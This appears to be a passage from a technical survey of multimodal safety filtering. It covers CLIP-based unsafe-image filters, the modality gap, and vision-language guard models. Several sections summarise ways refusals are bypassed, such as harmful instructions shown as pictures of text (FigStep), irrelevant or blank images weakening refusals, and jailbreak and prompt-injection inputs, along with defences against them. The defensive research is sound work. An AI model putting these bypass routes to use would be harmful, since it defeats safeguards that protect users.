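In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) built a filter that finds the nearest match to each image among 500 neutral examples, 500 pornographic ones and 500 suggestive ones that serve as a buffer for uncertain cases. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the nearest example was pornographic for 91.6% of unsafe images, suggestive for 8.2% and neutral for 0.2%. For neutral images, the nearest example was neutral in 89.4% of cases and pornographic in 4.0%. DINO, an encoder trained without any text, was less accurate, at 86.8%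 on unsafe images and 79.0% on neutral ones.

They also dropped the buffer and compared the filter with a detector that LAION had trained on 240,000 labelled images.

| Filter | Neutral images accepted (%) | Unsafe images detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's trained detector | 98.2 | 99.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, ordinary CLIP | 95.4 | 99.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, retrained CLIP | 92.2 | 98.4 |

The retrained encoder gave up some accuracy here in exchange for much better resistance to deliberate evasion.

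With 1,000 examples, less than 1% of the detector's training data, the ordinary CLIP filter found almost as many unsafe images as the trained detector. But in a stream of a million images, 1,000 of them unsafe, it would block about 46,000 harmless images, compared with 18,000 for the detector.

These detection rates are not comparable with the F1 scores from UnsafeBench. LAION's detector appears to be the same NSFW_Detector that scored only 0.783 on UnsafeBench's real images. Croce and colleagues used clear examples of each class, whereas many of the harmless images in UnsafeBench resemble unsafe ones. The difficulty of the test images can therefore affect the score more than the type of filter does.

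A filter that uses example images requires its operator to obtain unsafe images for every new category, although it only needs to store their embeddings. A nearest-neighbour filter also labels every image, even one unlike any of the examples. Adding written concepts to the same collection would not help with such images, because an example image would nearly always score higher than a relevant text.

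### Filtering the prompt

An image generator can also check the prompt before it makes an image, to avoid generating one that a later filter would block. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which compares the prompt's embedding with those of known unsafe prompts and blocks the request if any similarity exceeds a threshold. All of these embeddings come from the text encoder, so the threshold includes the offset between two texts and remains valid as long as the encoder does not change.

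*Disciplined Diffusion* replaces the single threshold with a comparison between harmful and harmless prompts. A small network first transforms the CLIP text embedding to separate the two groups. The system then finds the prompt's nearest neighbours in each group and compares how close they are. A constant added to every similarity would cancel out, as it does in Q16.

The main weakness of a prompt filter is that a safe prompt can produce an unsafe image, or the reverse. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite harmless captions around unsafe concepts, generated an image from each new caption, and labelled the captions and images separately. About 14% of the unsafe images came from captions labelled safe, so a prompt filter would miss them even if it judged every caption correctly. About 37% of the captions labelled unsafe produced safe images.

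Automatic classifiers assigned these labels. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, people agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels, so some of the mismatches are labelling errors. The captions were also written to be unsafe, so the percentages would differ for ordinary prompts. Still, a filter on the finished image can catch cases that no prompt filter can.

### An alarm for wrong predictions

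A second comparison can flag when CLIP has probably chosen the wrong label, rather than block images itself. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, TrustVLM, in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*. They cite the modality gap as a reason not to rely on image-text similarity alone.

TrustVLM averages the embeddings of 16 labelled images per class to get a prototype $P_y$ for each class y. CLIP then labels a new image x by zero-shot classification. If it chooses class $\hat y$, the confidence score is

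$$\kappa(x)=\max_y p(y\mid x)+\cos(e_x,P_{\hat y})$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability from the text comparison and $e_x$ is the image's embedding. A score below a chosen threshold sends the prediction to a person for review.

Suppose CLIP labels one dog photograph "dog" and another "seaplane", both with a probability of 0.90. The first has a cosine of 0.74 with the dog prototype, and the second has a cosine of 0.45 with the seaplane prototype. Adding the probability and the cosine gives confidence scores of 1.64 and 1.35, so flagging scores below 1.5 catches only the mistake. The text comparison alone could not separate the two photographs. It can also give a high probability on slight evidence. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a cosine lead of 0.05 over a single competing class gives a probability above 99%.

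Across 17 datasets, Dong and colleagues report that their largest improvements over earlier alarms were 9.14% in AUC and 32.42% in the share of wrong predictions that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of correct ones. Also using the prototypes for classification raised accuracy by 5.65% on average. The datasets covered subjects such as pets, aircraft and satellite images, so the results do not show how well the alarm would catch a safety filter's errors.

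The gap probably doesn't explain why TrustVLM works. Dong and colleagues point out that "dog" and "seaplane" differ by 0.13 in image-text similarity and by 0.29 in image-image similarity. But if the gap were a constant offset, it would cancel when one score is subtracted from another, and the two differences would be equal. The 16 labelled images supply information about each class that its written description lacks. TrustVLM can also take its prototypes from a stronger image encoder than CLIP's.

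### Moving unsafe content within the space

Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP change the encoders so that unsafe inputs receive the embeddings of harmless ones. A generator that uses the new text encoder should then turn an unsafe prompt into a harmless picture of a similar scene.

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP on 165,000 sets of four items: a harmless image $v$ with its caption $t$, and an unsafe version of each, $v^*$ and $t^*$. If T and V are the encoders in training and $T_0$ and $V_0$ are frozen copies of the originals, one part of the loss is

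$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(T(t_i^*),T_0(t_i)\big)+\cos\big(V(v_i^*),V_0(v_i)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves each unsafe caption towards its paired harmless caption and each unsafe image towards its paired harmless image. A contrastive loss also matches unsafe captions with harmless images, and unsafe images with harmless captions. Two further losses keep harmless items near their original embeddings and preserve the match between harmless images and captions. The terms in the formula move items within their own modality's region, so they do not train the model to close the gap.

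Using Safe-CLIP's text encoder in Stable Diffusion cut the share of unsafe images from 26.2% to 3.6% on prompts from the same dataset as the encoder's training data. Much of this protection did not carry over to prompts unlike the training data. On I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that people had written for image generators, the share fell only from 35.7% to 22.2%.

The training data also contained many wrong labels because the method treated every generated item as unsafe. ShieldCLIP, published in September 2026, uses a separate safety label for each caption and image.

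| Generated caption and image | Share of pairs (%) | What ShieldCLIP's training does |
|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 52.3 | Moves both towards the harmless originals and keeps them matched to each other |
| Unsafe caption, safe image | 30.5 | Moves only the caption |
| Safe caption, unsafe image | 8.4 | Moves only the image |
| Both safe | 8.8 | Keeps both near their original embeddings |

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues compared the three encoders in image generation, search and captioning. The table gives the percentage of outputs or first search results that were harmful. ViSUv2 is ShieldCLIP's dataset. LLaVA generated the captions, using each image encoder in turn.

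| Test | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, I2P prompts | 38.1 | 21.8 | 3.5 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, ViSUv2 prompts | 25.4 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| SDXL, I2P prompts | 33.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Image search with unsafe text, ViSUv2 | 95.2 | 62.9 | 3.5 |
| Text search with unsafe images, ViSUv2 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 20.8 |
| Captions for sexual images | 58.6 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
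| Captions for morally negative images | 8.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

NudeNet and Q16, the classifiers used to judge the generated images, had also labelled the images in ShieldCLIP's training data. LlavaGuard, which was not used for the labelling, gave a similar result, with the share of harmful images on I2P falling from 24.8% to 1.8%. Human annotators preferred ShieldCLIP's images to Safe-CLIP's for safety in 88.1% of 400 comparisons, with ties split equally.

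The new data and the new loss each account for much of the improvement. On I2P, 8.1% of the images produced were harmful with Safe-CLIP's method and the new data, 7.4% with ShieldCLIP's method and the old data, and 3.5% with ShieldCLIP's method and the new data. That last combination did worse than Safe-CLIP's method on the new data only in text search with unsafe images from ViSUv2, at 20.8% against 15.2%.

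An ablation shows that such training can easily damage comparisons between modalities. When Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues removed the contrastive losses and kept only the cosine terms, harmful results fell to 0% in image search and rose to 100% in text search. In each search, one group of candidates seems to have outranked the other for every query, much as texts outrank images in a mixed index. The quality of generated images also fell sharply. With all the losses in place, stronger redirection lowered harmful generations from 1.0% to 0.7% but made images less realistic and less faithful to their prompts.

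These encoders are unsuitable for detecting unsafe content. If a violent photograph has nearly the same embedding as a harmless one, a filter that compares the photograph with the word "violence" will probably let it through, and an investigator searching for violent images may see only harmless ones. In that case, the low percentages for image search in the table would be a failure. A developer who uses ShieldCLIP in a generator should run the safety filter on a separate, unmodified encoder.

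### A test that changes only the gap

None of these studies changes only the gap and then counts a filter's errors, so they do not show how many errors the gap causes. A test of this could use a frozen CLIP model, the checker's rule and two kinds of labelled images, such as photographs and AI-generated pictures. The experimenter would first tune one threshold per concept on some of the photographs.

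The next step is to shift every image embedding along the component of the gap vector on which all the concept embeddings have the same value. If the shifted embeddings are not rescaled, this adds the same amount to every score. Errors on the remaining photographs should then change if the thresholds stay fixed. If the thresholds move by the same amount as the scores, errors should return exactly to their earlier level. The algebra guarantees this return, so testing for it mainly checks that the experiment works.

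The experimenter would apply the thresholds from the photographs to the AI-generated pictures, first with the original embeddings and then after a correction that gives harmless pictures of both kinds the same average embedding. If the correction removes most of the extra errors, a changed offset caused them. As a control, the experimenter would shift the embeddings by the same distance in a random direction.

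An easier check is to calculate each concept score's AUC for distinguishing unsafe from safe images within each kind of image. The AUC does not depend on a threshold. If it is equally high for both kinds but the filter makes more errors on one, the operator needs new thresholds. If the AUC is lower for one kind, changing the thresholds cannot restore the lost accuracy, and the filter needs better concepts, a better encoder or labelled examples.

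## Guard models that read both images and text

A guard model built on a generative vision-language model computes its verdict from image and text together, so the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings does not directly affect the decision. But image and text representations can also be separated inside the generative model, and several research teams think this separation explains why a model may refuse a harmful request in text but answer it once an image is attached.

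### How an image enters a language model

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, describe the usual design, which LLaVA follows:

1. A vision encoder, often CLIP's, turns the image into a series of vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576.
2. A small network called the projector converts each vector to the size of the language model's word vectors.
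3. The language model processes the converted image vectors and the text as one sequence, and each layer updates an internal state at every position.
4. The state at the last position determines the next word, which in a guard model can be the verdict.

In pretraining, developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projector, using captioned images. If h stands for the encoder's vectors and f for the projector, the loss is

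$$L_{\text{pre}}=-\log P\big(\text{caption}\mid f(h)\big)$$

Unlike InfoNCE, this loss never compares an image vector with a text vector. The converted image vectors can lie anywhere in the language model's input space, as long as the model can still produce the caption. In one LLaVA model, Yang and colleagues found that image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other.

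The projector can remove a constant offset in the encoder's output. The projector's first layer multiplies each vector by a matrix W and adds a constant b. If each image vector is h + g, where g is the same for every image, then $W(h+g)+b=Wh+(b+Wg)$, so training can cancel g by adjusting b. Mean-centring CLIP's final embeddings would therefore not remove a gap inside the generative model.

Research on the subject measures two things. The internal gap is the separation between the states at image positions and those at text positions. The image-induced shift is the change in the state at the last position when an image is added to the text. A model could have a large internal gap but only a small shift, for example if its later layers made little use of the image.

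### Refusals that fail when an image is present

*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 972 harmful requests, each in a text-only version and an image-text version with the same intent. The average refusal rate of four open models was about 32 percentage points lower for the image-text versions. The rate was 26 points lower for GPT-5.4-mini and 22 points lower for Gemini-3-Flash.

To check whether the image-text versions expressed the harmful intent less clearly, the team used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to judge whether each pair had the same intent. Both models classified at least 97% of the harmful pairs as having the same intent. When the open models failed to refuse, 83% to 98% of their answers addressed the harmful request at least partly, so they could usually interpret enough of the request to answer it.

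Reasoning models have the same weakness. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) added written safety guidance to the input of three such models and tested them on FigStep, a benchmark that presents harmful instructions as pictures of text. Moving the instructions from text to image raised the share of successful attacks from 0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision and from 2.0% to 21.0% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

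An image can weaken refusals even when it has no content. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written questions paired with harmless images that aren't needed to answer them. LLaVA-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the questions without images, 61.5% with the images, and 56.9% with a blank image instead. On a second set, made up of jailbreak prompts (text written to get round a model's safety training), adding images raised the unsafe rate less, from 12.7% to 21.5%.

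### Reversing the shift

Liu and colleagues plotted LLaVA's last-position states and found that inputs with images, including blank ones, formed clusters separate from text-only inputs. This is only an association between shifted states and unsafe answers. Their method, CMRM, tests the connection by changing the states while the model runs:

$$h^*=h+\alpha\,(h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{blank}})$$

Here h is the last-position state for the real input, $h_{\text{text}}$ is the state for the text alone, and $h_{\text{blank}}$ is the state for the text with a meaningless image. The number α sets the strength of the correction. One version computes the difference for each input, which requires extra runs of the model. Another uses less compute by applying one direction to a whole dataset.

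The first version cut LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, and the second cut it to 5.4%. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points or less. Reversing the shift restored refusals without retraining, which is good evidence that the shift suppresses refusals in LLaVA.

The size of the recovery is less surprising given how the correction works. If the input image is the meaningless one, then $h=h_{\text{blank}}$, and at α = 1 the formula replaces the state with $h_{\text{text}}$, the last-position state the model would have without an image. VLSafe's images are irrelevant to its questions, so its inputs come close to this case. The correction also reverses everything that a blank image changes, which may include more than a difference between modalities.

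### A smaller gap during pretraining

Yang and colleagues studied the internal gap instead. They measured it with the Modality Integration Rate (MIR), which adds up a distance between image and text states over all layers and takes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{MIR}=\log\sum_k\Big[\|\mu_k^v-\mu_k^t\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_k^v+\Sigma_k^t-2(\Sigma_k^v\Sigma_k^t)^{1/2}\big)\Big]$$

The vectors $\mu_k^v$ and $\mu_k^t$ are the mean image and text states at layer k, and the matrices $\Sigma_k^v$ and $\Sigma_k^t$ describe the spread of those states. The calculation first discards outliers and rescales the states so that text states have an average length of one.

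Models with a higher MIR gave more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 when the team measured MIR after fine-tuning and 0.78 when they measured it after pretraining. The paper calls these correlations strong, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above 0.88 with five models. The paper counts five models but names only four. The models also differed in training data and design.

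Their intervention, REGAP, adds a penalty during pretraining equal to the average squared distance between each image vector $v_a$ and each text vector $t_b$ at the language model's input. With $\bar v$ and $\bar t$ for the two means, the penalty splits into three parts:

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a,b}\|v_a-t_b\|^2=\|\bar v-\bar t\|^2+\frac1m\sum_a\|v_a-\bar v\|^2+\frac1n\sum_b\|t_b-\bar t\|^2$$

The text vectors are fixed at this stage, so training can only bring the image and text means closer together and reduce the spread of the image vectors. REGAP therefore changes more than the gap. Reducing the spread could also make refusals more common by removing some of the differences between image vectors and so weakening the image's influence. The average score on ten general tests fell only from 49.6 to 48.5, which suggests that most of the useful image information survived.

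Yang and colleagues tested REGAP and CMRM on the same LLaVA model. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Test | Main source of harm | Text only | No correction | CMRM | REGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, web images | Text | 26.1 | 68.3 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| HADES, adversarial images | Text | 26.1 | 59.1 | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures of words | Image | 2.6 | 30.4 | 32.8 | 25.9 |
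| MM-SafetyBench, generated images with words | Image | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 36.4 |
| FigStep | Image | 0.5 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 58.8 |

Both methods helped much more when the harmful request was in the text. CMRM's results follow from its design, because it moves the state towards the one for the text alone, and in FigStep that text is harmless. Over all seven tests, REGAP lowered the average from 50.4% to 44.8%, compared with 12.4% for text-only requests, so it recovered only about 15% of the lost safety.

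The results for other models were better. REGAP lowered the average for ShareGPT4V from 39.5% to 30.6% and its FigStep figure from 46.9% to 35.1%. Applying the penalty deeper in the LLaVA model did not help. The unsafe rate stayed at about 63% on HADES web images and rose slightly on the benchmark's original images. The internal gap probably contributes to unsafe answers, but these experiments do not support treating it as the main cause.

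### Refusal directions learned from text

A model's tendency to refuse can be measured along a single direction. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, find this direction by subtracting the average state for harmless text that the model answers from the average state for harmful text that it refuses. If $\hat d$ is this direction scaled to length one, the dot product $h\cdot\hat d$ measures how far a state $h$ lies towards refusal.

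In Gemma 3, the internal states for both harmless and harmful images pointed strongly towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues removed this shared component by averaging the states for plain images in random colours and subtracting that average from every state, much as mean-centring does for embeddings. Afterwards, the states for harmful images pointed towards refusal and those for harmless images pointed away from it.

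Their measure of separation, the difference in average cosine between harmful and harmless images, rose across layers and models. Subtracting μ cannot improve the separation in dot products, however, because

$$(\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\mu)\cdot\hat d-(\bar h_{\text{harmless}}-\mu)\cdot\hat d=(\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}})\cdot\hat d$$

Centring removes a large part that the states share, which shortens them and can therefore increase the cosine difference. The practical benefit is a better zero point. The team's method, MARS, strengthens refusal only when the dot product is positive, so without centring it would also push harmless images towards refusal.

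Zhang, Li and colleagues found a shift in the other direction. They used text to estimate a boundary past which models usually refuse, and most harmful image-text inputs fell on the side where models answer. Both results can be true because a state can point somewhat towards refusal without reaching the boundary. The teams also used different models and tasks. In both cases, a zero point or boundary that works for text fails for images, just as a threshold in CLIP's space fails when an offset changes.

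When Zhang, Li and colleagues pushed image-text states across the boundary, the models refused even harmless requests. This shows that the refusal mechanism learned from text still works with images, but not that the models recognised harm. Fine-tuning the models to place harmful image-text inputs inside the boundary raised the average refusal rate to 99% and reduced performance on general tasks by less than 2%.

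### Carrying refusal signals to image-text inputs

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied harmless-looking text that becomes dangerous because of the accompanying image. Their intervention, SRT, adds a learned direction to the model's states. The starting point is

$$v=\bar h_{\text{harmful text}}-\bar h_{\text{risky image-text}}$$

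where the first average covers requests that the model refuses and the second covers requests that it wrongly answers. Adding this direction usually increased refusals of harmless questions too. At some middle layers, though, it affected risky inputs much more. SRT starts from one of those layers and adjusts the direction to keep its effect on risky inputs while reducing its effect on harmless ones. The model itself stays frozen.

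The table compares the percentage of unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B with SRT and with ShiftDC, an earlier method that corrects the shift caused by images. HoliSafe is a benchmark that labels the image and the text separately.

| Test | Source of harm | Original | ShiftDC | SRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO | Only the combination | 46.7 | 42.5 | 19.8 |
| HoliSafe, both harmless | Only the combination | 56.7 | 86.5 | 19.4 |
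| VLSBench | Image | 34.1 | 35.1 | 1.5 |
| FigStep | Image | 28.6 | 22.8 | 8.2 |
| HoliSafe, harmful image | Image | 92.5 | 80.6 | 64.5 |

SRT's training used 300 VLSBench examples, so the other rows are better evidence that it transfers. On SIUO, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so indiscriminate refusal does not explain the improvement. ShiftDC's weak results are evidence that correcting the shift is not enough for these inputs.

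Xiao and colleagues also examined 200 of the original model's failures. In 37% of them, the answer ignored the risky part of the image, and in the other 63% it addressed that part but drew no conclusion about safety. In one case, the model identified a firearm and gave tips for swapping its parts. A gap that hid the image's content from the language model could explain only the first kind of failure.

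The team suggests that attention is part of the explanation. In requests with harmful text, the harmful words received 16.2% of the model's attention to text. When the model failed on images, the harmful parts of the image received 3.0% of its attention to the image. These percentages are not directly comparable, because an image usually has many more positions than a short question. However, adding the SRT direction increased attention to the harmful parts.

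### Probes on internal states

The experiments so far concern chat models that should refuse harmful requests. Guard models have a different task, and their developers can train them to label images, so they may not share the chat models' weakness. No study cited here measures the modality gap inside a dedicated guard model and relates it to the model's errors.

One kind of guard takes its verdict directly from internal states. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, run a frozen vision-language model once and record its last-position state at each layer. At every layer, their detector finds the nearest states from a labelled collection and computes the share that came from malicious inputs. It flags the input if the average share over a chosen range of layers reaches a threshold. (Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGuard*, build a detector on CLIP's image and text features instead.)

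The table gives error rates in percent. A prompt injection is an input meant to override an application's instructions. The last two rows show general models that were prompted to classify each input.

| Detector | Missed text jailbreaks | Missed text injections | Missed image jailbreaks | Missed image injections | False alarms, text | False alarms, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 39 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 11 |
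| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 20 | 25 | 24 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 30 | 76 | 100 | 59 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 7 | 1 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4 | 8 | 38 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

The two general models missed far more attacks in images than in text. SALLIE's results varied with the model whose internal states it used. With Phi-3.5's states, it caught all 646 image attacks but missed about a third of the text attacks, and with SmolVLM2's it missed every image jailbreak. The labelled collection contained both images and text, so these results do not show whether a probe fitted only on text works on images. If image and text states lie apart, an image's nearest neighbours in the collection will mostly be other images, so the internal gap does little harm.

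Thresholds still need separate tuning. The Phi-3.5 detector flagged a text when malicious inputs made up at least 65% of its neighbours, but flagged an image at only 6%. It also used different layers and numbers of neighbours for each. In another test, Azov and colleagues used one set of image settings for several models. Retuning only the threshold for Phi-3.5 raised the F1 score on images from 0.50 to 0.99.

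A threshold can also fail on new data. The target was false alarms on at most 0.1% of harmless inputs, but the rates in the table reach 11%. With Gemma-3, the detector missed all 140 injections from Astra but only 1% of those from VPI-Bench. Both sources were images, so the difference between text and images cannot explain the different miss rates.

### Guard models that fail on photographs

*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, tested guard models on images with no accompanying text. The table gives F1 scores, with averages over six image datasets and nine datasets of written queries.

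| Model | Sexual images | Weapons | Violence | Average, images | Average, text queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-Vision | 0.828 | 0.003 | 0.188 | 0.470 | not tested |
| LlamaGuard4 | 0.849 | 0.663 | 0.672 | 0.660 | not tested |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.840 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.919 | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.874 |

LlamaGuard3-Vision almost never flagged weapons. Its score was 0.0025, so if all its alarms were correct, it found about one weapon image in 800. It did well on sexual images. A gap between all images and all texts should affect both categories, so it is a poor explanation for the difference.

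The Ant Group team attributes the low scores to training guard models mainly on text and recommends a balanced set of training images. GuardReasoner-VL's results support this view, since it also combines image and text in one generative model but scores about as well on images as on text. The low scores may also reflect a disagreement over labels. For example, the test counts a photograph of a gun with no request attached as unsafe, but it may be harmless under the rules that LlamaGuard3-Vision learned. Stating the test's rules in the prompt and rescoring the model would help distinguish between the two explanations.

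### Harm that exists only in the combination

In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including general models and dedicated guards. The first four columns of numbers give the percentage of harmful inputs each model detected, and the last two give false alarms. An asterisk marks a version that the team fine-tuned as a guard.

| Model | Text | Image | Image with text | SIUO | False alarms, suspicious wording | False alarms, blank image |
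|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of tested models | 86 | 89 | 83 | 39 | 46 | 26 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 86 | 93 | 44 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 87 | 97 | 98 | 73 | 74 | 0 |
| MultiGuard | 96 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 84 | 79 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 89 | 96 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 0 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 80 | 80 | 71 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5* | 93 | 91 | 91 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

On average, the models detected harmful images as often as harmful text, which is evidence against a general weakness on images. They did much worse on SIUO, where the image and text are harmless on their own but dangerous together.

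Harm of this kind can defeat a guard that judges the modalities separately. Take a photograph of peanuts and one of a glass of wine, with two questions: "My friend has a nut allergy. Can I serve her this?" and "My friend is driving home. Can I serve her this?" Peanuts are dangerous in the first case and wine in the second, while the other two combinations are harmless. Suppose a guard adds an image score I to a text score T. Then

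$$(I_{\text{nuts}}+T_{\text{allergy}})+(I_{\text{wine}}+T_{\text{driving}})=(I_{\text{nuts}}+T_{\text{driving}})+(I_{\text{wine}}+T_{\text{allergy}})$$

The scores of the two dangerous pairs add up to the same total as the scores of the two harmless pairs, so no threshold can have both dangerous pairs above it and both harmless pairs below it. Removing a constant offset doesn't help, because it changes all four scores by the same amount. A generative model can learn how the image changes the meaning of the text, but only if its training data includes examples that require it.

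The two MiniCPM-o-4.5 rows compare the model before and after ordinary guard training. Fine-tuning on text, images and audio raised detection on FigStep from 22% to 74%, but on SIUO only from 12% to 17%. Much of the low initial FigStep score was therefore due to a lack of such training. Wang and colleagues did not measure the internal gap before and after training, so a change in the gap could account for some of the improvement.

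### False alarms on harmless images

A high detection rate can mean that a guard flags almost everything. For the "suspicious wording" test, Wang and colleagues paired harmless images with questions typical of jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B flagged 73% of the dangerous SIUO inputs and 74% of these harmless ones, while OmniGuard-7B flagged 8% and 3%. Much of the difference between the two guards on SIUO may therefore come from how readily they flag inputs rather than how well they combine the information in the image and text.

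The wording alone seems to trigger many of these alarms, so the guards are relying too much on the text. Some models also flagged harmful queries after the team had removed the harmful content by replacing the images with plain white ones. MultiGuard, a classifier trained on internal states, flagged 79% of these altered queries, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an untuned general model, flagged 99%. Six of the 15 models flagged none.

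Fine-tuning can make false alarms more common. It raised Qwen3-Omni-30B's detection of harmful image-text inputs from 82% to 96%, but also raised its false alarm rate on blank images from 19% to 49%. An operator who retrains a guard on more harmful images should therefore also include harmless images with similar wording, and measure false alarms separately for text, images and combinations of the two.
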